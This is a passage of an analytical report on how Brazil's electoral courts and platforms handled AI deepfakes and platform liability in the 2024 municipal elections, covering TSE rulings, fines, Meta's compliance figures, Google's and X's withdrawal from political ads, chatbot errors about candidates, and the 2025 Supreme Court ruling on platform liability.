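The court also held that the deepfake ban applies only to electoral propaganda, and that streaming a party convention online does not automatically turn an endorsement made there into early campaigning. Press accounts differ on which question split the judges 5–2. Meio News reports that it was whether to limit the ban to propaganda, while The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reports that it was the definition.

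The outcomes of the two cases are compatible. Leitão's video was a campaign post by a candidate, while the majority treated the Bolsonaro video as part of a party event before the official candidacy. The majority seems to have allowed the Bolsonaro video for that reason rather than because it looked unrealistic.

The reasoning in the two rulings conflicts. Leitão argued that his video was crude and did not look real, but in May the full court upheld his fine without considering how realistic it was, which the September definition would have required. The conflict remains even if realism is treated as a quality of the video and deception as its effect on voters, so that a flawless fake of Obama speaking slang would be realistic even though nobody believed it.

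Six of the seven judges took part in both cases, so a change of judges does not explain the shift. Nunes Marques, Mendonça and Antonio Carlos Ferreira joined the unanimous May ruling against Leitão, then formed the September majority with Dias Toffoli, who had not sat in the earlier case. Cueva, Azevedo Marques and Estela Aranha dissented.

The realism requirement seems to have come from the judges rather than from a change in the rule. The TSE amended its propaganda rules in March 2026 with *Resolução nº 23.755*, but the wording of the deepfake ban appears to have stayed the same. The May ruling quotes paragraph 1 as worded in the 2024 resolution and mentions no later amendment. *Desinformação e uso de IA nas eleições 2026*, a guide from the federal prosecutors (MPF), also describes the ban in the 2024 terms.

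### Is the ban too broad?

A flat ban is easier for local judges to apply. They have to rule within days, often without technical help, and it is easier to determine whether a candidate used a synthetic voice than whether voters would have believed it. A ban also avoids relying on labels and context, which get lost when people forward a clip, so that a joke from a candidate's profile can look like fact in a family chat.

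The better argument for the ban is that deepfakes can give a candidate an unfair advantage even when they fool no one. A grandfather who governed a city four times is a valuable supporter, but a dead man cannot agree to campaign. The hug may move viewers even if they know it never happened. Leitão likewise used the fame of four celebrities without any sign of their consent. Judging deepfakes only by whether they fooled voters ignores this advantage.

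Still, these arguments do not justify a ban as wide as paragraph 1. A narrower rule could protect consent and identity by forbidding campaigns to simulate real people without their permission. Paragraph 1 forbids even authorized simulations, and it also covers fictitious people, who have no rights to protect. The opening clause of Article 9-C already bans harmful falsehoods made with any technique, so paragraph 1 mostly extends the ban to material that is true, harmless or funny.

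The rule's breadth has also made enforcement uneven. Amaral won her case over a face placed on Ken, Leitão was punished for a joke about celebrities, and Bruno Reis's dancing videos led to no known punishment. Some of this comes from differences between courts and stages of the campaign. But when a rule covers so much harmless content, a lot depends on which judge hears the case and whether a rival complains.

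The realism test of September 2026 protects satire better, though perhaps only temporarily. The Ken video was safe in São Paulo partly because it looked silly. As the tools improve, campaigns will be able to make absurd scenes that look exactly like real footage, and a judge who considers only image quality will have to ban them. Judges would do better to ask whether an ordinary viewer would mistake the scene for a recording of a real event. The realism test also doesn't protect harmless videos that are meant to look real, such as those that use an authorized clone of a candidate's own voice.

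### Fines, but no known removals from office

Courts punished AI content from 2024 mainly with removal orders and fines. The usual fine, under Article 57-D of the Elections Law, is R$5,000 to R$30,000, according to TRE-MT's *Atualização em Direito Eleitoral com foco nas Eleições de 2026*. Leitão's fine was R$15,000, near the middle of that range, and the TSE found no grounds for the reduction his lawyers requested. No study gives a total for the fines imposed.

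No candidate is known to have lost a registration or mandate over AI content from 2024. There is no such case among the regional rulings that Caballero and colleagues discuss or the TSE decisions on deepfakes described here. A removal in a small town could have gone unnoticed, especially since the IDP study ended before the vote and these cases take years.

The type of lawsuit partly explains this. Fernandes brought a complaint about irregular propaganda, which leads to removal of the material and a fine. To unseat a winner, an opponent or prosecutor normally has to bring a separate action for abuse of power and prove that the abuse was serious.

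On the day it ruled against Leitão, the TSE upheld a finding of abuse of power in another 2024 race, where a religious leader had promoted candidates from the pulpit and announced a plan to elect 120 councilors, according to TRE-MG's *Informativo de Jurisprudência nº 207* (2026). The court looked for misuse of the church and harm to equality between candidates, a standard that a TikTok joke would be unlikely to meet.

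Paragraph 2 of Article 9-C, which classes every deepfake as such an abuse, was supposed to make this unnecessary. In Leitão's case, the TSE called the ban objective, but the penalty it upheld was only the fine. This spared candidates a disproportionate punishment for harmless videos. It also means there is no known case from 2024 in which Moraes's threat of disqualification was carried out.

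## What platforms did, and the dispute over their liability

No court is known to have applied the 2024 resolution's main platform rules during that year's elections. For *Current Challenges in Digital Elections* (2025), Kira, Iglesias Keller and colleagues emailed the TSE in May 2025 to ask about these rules. The court replied that it had found no precedents applying Article 9-D, on preventive measures, or Article 9-E, on liability. The researchers also found no documented case of a court making a platform circulate a correction free of charge.

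The Weizenbaum Institute, a German center for research on the internet and society, published the paper. The paper discloses that seven of its eight authors had sat with Moraes and Cármen Lúcia on a TSE committee whose advice helped shape the rules. They had some reason to present the rules favorably, so their finding that courts never used two central articles is more credible than their praise for the resolution. They also left Article 9-E out of the rules they wanted the TSE to keep for 2026.

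A search for precedents could miss a local judge's order that nobody appealed. But a ruling that made a large platform pay for leaving up a deepfake would probably have led to an appeal and wide press coverage.

### Agreements without penalties

Platforms mostly dealt with the TSE through voluntary agreements. Cármen Lúcia and Meta's Brazilian subsidiary signed one on 2 August 2024, which the TSE (2024) published. The agreement gave the court a "megaphone", a notice in users' Facebook and Instagram feeds about registration deadlines and voting days. It also connected Meta to SIADE, the TSE's alert system for electoral disinformation. The TSE would screen complaints and forward those that looked unlawful, with a 24-hour deadline.

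Under the agreement, a forwarded complaint did not oblige Meta to do anything beyond its own policies, and the company would face no liability or sanctions if it broke its commitments.

In its agreement, also published by the TSE (2024), Google promised training for court staff, links to official information and an email address for complaints, which Google would judge under its own policies. The agreement contains nothing about AI or advertising. X agreed to cooperate with the TSE's disinformation center as far as its "technical and commercial capacity" allowed, according to the TSE's *Memorando de Entendimento* (2024).

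SIADE received 5,250 reports between 4 June and 27 October 2024, a third of them about WhatsApp, according to CIEDDE's *Dados consolidados*. Kira and colleagues note that the TSE received more than 15,000 complaints about disinformation in the four months before the 2022 general election.

### What Meta removed

The most detailed figures come from a report that Meta (2024) published in December to comply with the resolution. They cover 1 August to 31 October.

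| Measure | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts and accounts Meta acted on after reports from the TSE, users and others | Fewer than 100 |
| Court decisions ordering restrictions on Facebook, Instagram or Threads content | More than 3,000 |
| Political ads accepted | More than 1.7 million |
| Political ads labeled "digitally created" | More than 26,000 |
| WhatsApp accounts the TSE reported | More than 1,000 |
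| WhatsApp accounts banned because of those reports | More than 20 |

There were at least 30 court orders for every action Meta took after a report. SIADE received about 2,200 reports about Facebook, Instagram and Threads, though over a longer period, so either the TSE screened out most of them or Meta found no violation. WhatsApp had already banned more than 70 of the accounts the TSE reported. It cleared more than 900 others, mostly because it saw no sign of automated or bulk messaging.

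Meta does not state how many of the 3,000 orders it obeyed, or how quickly. It says WhatsApp complied on time, within its technical capabilities, with more than 120 orders to restrict accounts and more than 210 to hand over user data. It also reports 2.9 million removals in Brazil for harassment, hate speech and incitement to violence, but these come from ordinary moderation of all content. Meta gives no figure for deepfakes.

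About 1.5 percent of the political ads had the "digitally created" label, but advertisers had to declare their own use of AI, so nobody knows how many others should have had it. Meta also labeled photorealistic images made with its own AI tool or those of six other companies. That policy would not have covered most of the fakes DFRLab counted, which were mainly video and audio.

No comparable election figures from Google, TikTok or X have come to light. Google removed 201.2 million ads in Brazil in 2024, according to its *2024 Relatório de Segurança de Anúncios*, but that total covers all types of ads over the whole year.

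### Google and X stopped selling political ads

Article 27-A of the resolution requires platforms that sell political advertising to keep a public library of the ads. The library must be searchable and show in real time who paid for each ad, how much they spent and whom the ad reached. Meta already had such a library and added data on targeting and reach.

Google instead banned political ads in Brazil from May. Its *Update to Political Content policy (April 2024)* (2024) cites the resolution and covers ads about elections, parties and government proposals, among other subjects. X removed Brazil from its list of countries where it accepts political ads just as the 60-day deadline for the library expired, Itabira Online reported.

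*Google Reduces Transparency of Political Ads in Brazil and Disobeys TSE Resolution* (2024), by NetLab at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro (UFRJ), criticizes Google's decision to ban political ads and argues that the company moderated them inefficiently. An ad library would be empty if Google sold no political ads, but if some get past the ban, researchers have no proper way to find them.

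This is the clearest case of the resolution changing what a platform did. It also defeated part of the rule's purpose, which was to let the public see who paid for political ads.

### Chatbots gave wrong answers about candidates

Google had promised to restrict its Gemini chatbot's answers about politics. In late September, the newspaper Jornal da Paraíba showed that Gemini was still providing information about candidates for mayor of João Pessoa, according to Data Privacy Brasil. Days after the first round, it answered questions about candidates in six of the 15 state capitals holding runoffs. It generated a false claim that Fuad Noman had already won reelection in Belo Horizonte, where he still faced a runoff against Bruno Engler.

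Meta began releasing its chatbot in Brazil on 9 October, between the two rounds. Days before the runoff in São Paulo, the chatbot gave the wrong party for Mayor Ricardo Nunes and falsely said he had been a federal deputy who led Bolsonaro's government in Congress. Meta replied that the technology was new and might not always give the expected results.

The AI rules did not address this problem. Boselli, Nóbrega and colleagues (2026) point out in *Resolução 23.755/2026 do TSE e a propaganda eleitoral na internet* that the rules regulated chatbots that campaigns used to talk to voters, but not general assistants that voters consulted for information. In March 2026 the TSE barred AI providers from recommending or ranking candidates or expressing political preferences, even when a user asks. Those clauses concern bias, so a chatbot that names the wrong winner without favoring a candidate would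 not seem to break them.

### The block on X

On 30 August 2024, Moraes ordered internet providers to block X throughout Brazil. He acted as a Supreme Court justice, nearly three months after leaving the TSE. He ordered the block because X had defied his orders to suspend certain accounts, had not paid the resulting fines and had no legal representative in Brazil after closing its office there. The order had nothing to do with the AI rules. Moraes lifted the block on 8 October, two days after the first round, once X had complied.

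The block on X covered about five of the seven weeks of the first-round campaign. It probably weakened the monitoring of deepfakes on other platforms too, because DFRLab searched X for people discussing deepfakes. With most Brazilian users gone, fewer people were there to mention a fake they had seen on WhatsApp.

There are no figures on how the block on X affected removals. While it lasted, most people in Brazil could not see posts there, whether or not a judge had ordered their removal. But it did not stop people from posting, and the two fake images of Tabata Amaral on X went up a week into the block.

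### Did the TSE exceed its powers?

The legal objection to Article 9-E starts from Brazil's general internet law of 2014, the Marco Civil da Internet. Under Article 19 of that law, a platform was liable for a user's post only if it disobeyed a court order to remove it. The exceptions were copyright and intimate images shared without consent. Article 9-E required "immediate" removal and did not mention a court order.

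Kira and colleagues recount that Yasmin Curzi and co-authors questioned in March 2024 whether the TSE had the power to do this. Critics argue that the TSE may write rules to carry out electoral law but may not contradict a federal statute.

The conflict went beyond the internet law, since the Elections Law contains the same court-order requirement in Article 57-B, as Boselli and colleagues note. IRIS's *Contribuições à Resolução do TSE sobre propaganda eleitoral* (2026) also quotes the TSE's own campaign rules, which still barred judges from policing the content of online propaganda on their own initiative and cited Article 19 as the reason. The rules in 2024 could therefore be read to support both positions.

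Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of Brazilian digital-rights groups, warned in March 2024 that the new rules could seriously affect public debate. Kira and colleagues cite it among those who feared that platforms would remove borderline posts to protect themselves. Article 9-E did create that incentive, because a company risked liability for leaving up an illegal deepfake but faced no penalty under it for deleting a lawful joke. Moderators would also have had to decide immediately what counted as a deepfake, a question on which regional courts disagreed even after full hearings.

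In the preamble to the resolution, the TSE cites as its formal authority its general rule-making powers and Article 57-J of the Elections Law, which requires the court to regulate online campaigning in light of the technology available at each election. Kira and colleagues also defend the resolution on practical grounds, pointing out that Congress had shelved a bill on platform regulation after heavy lobbying by technology companies, and that ruling on posts one by one had overwhelmed the courts.

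The practical defense explains why the TSE acted, but it does not establish that the court had the power to do so. Article 57-J is a better argument, but the court-order requirement is one of the provisions that the TSE must regulate under that article, and it is hard to read a power to regulate a requirement as a power to drop it. The critics seem to be right on the law as it stood in February 2024.

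Boselli and colleagues point out that Article 9-E does not specify when the duty to remove content "immediately" begins. The duty could begin when someone publishes the post, when the platform learns that the post is illegal, when a user complains or when a judge issues an order. If it begins with the judge's order, the article is compatible with the internet law but adds little to it.

### The Supreme Court's 2025 ruling

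In June 2025 the Supreme Court held that Article 19 was partly unconstitutional because it did not sufficiently protect fundamental rights and democracy. The court replaced the single rule with several:

- For most illegal content, a platform is liable if it fails to act after a notice, without a court order.
- For paid ads and networks of artificial accounts, courts presume that the platform is liable unless it shows that it acted diligently.
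- For the most serious crimes, including crimes against democracy, platforms must take preventive measures and are liable for systemic failures.
- For defamation and related offenses, and for private messaging services, liability still requires a court order.

The ruling removed much of the basis for the objection that relied on the internet law, at least for the future. It did not decide whether the TSE had the power to adopt Article 9-E in 2024. The Supreme Court made an exception to its new rules for electoral legislation and the TSE's own regulations, which Kira and colleagues read as protecting the TSE's authority over electoral matters. But the exception also preserves the Elections Law, which still requires a court order. Boselli and colleagues argue that the Supreme Court's reasoning applies equally to that requirement, but the Court did not strike it down.

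Under the exceptions that remain in the general rules, a platform could still wait for a judge's order before acting on many deepfakes. The largest group of deepfakes in DFRLab's count accused candidates of crimes or misconduct, which will often be defamation, and WhatsApp was the main channel. Article 9-E, if valid and read strictly, would require the platform to act at once in these cases.

In March 2026 the TSE kept and widened Article 9-E. The article now covers AI content that breaks any of the resolution's bans, so a platform can be liable even for a correctly labeled deepfake. The TSE also added political violence against women and copies of posts that an electoral court has already ordered removed. It did not clarify what "immediately" means.

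### Could an unused rule still influence platforms?

A liability rule can work without lawsuits if companies change their behavior to avoid them, as happened to some extent in 2024. Meta opened a complaint channel and published its report to meet its duties under the resolution. It also stopped candidates and parties from advertising around each round of voting, as the rules required. Meta would probably have taken other measures anyway. It has signed agreements with the TSE in every election cycle since 2018, and it presents its AI labels as part of its approach to elections worldwide.

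There is little sign that Article 9-E had the same influence. If fear of liability had led Meta to delete whatever people reported, it would have acted on more than 100 posts and accounts. This is some evidence against the prediction of over-removal, but only for removals that followed reports. Meta's automated systems may have deleted lawful political posts, which its totals would not show.

Platforms responded most visibly to duties that were specific and easy to check, such as keeping an ad library or stopping ads on set dates. It was much harder to check whether a company had removed a deepfake "immediately", because nobody had settled when the duty began.

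For 2026 the TSE also requires platforms to file compliance plans with deadlines and measurable indicators for each duty, including those in Articles 9-D and 9-E. This requirement is easier to check, and the electoral courts have published Google's plan. But Boselli and colleagues note that it is tied to registration for selling election ads, so a platform can avoid it by leaving that market, as Google and X did in 2024.
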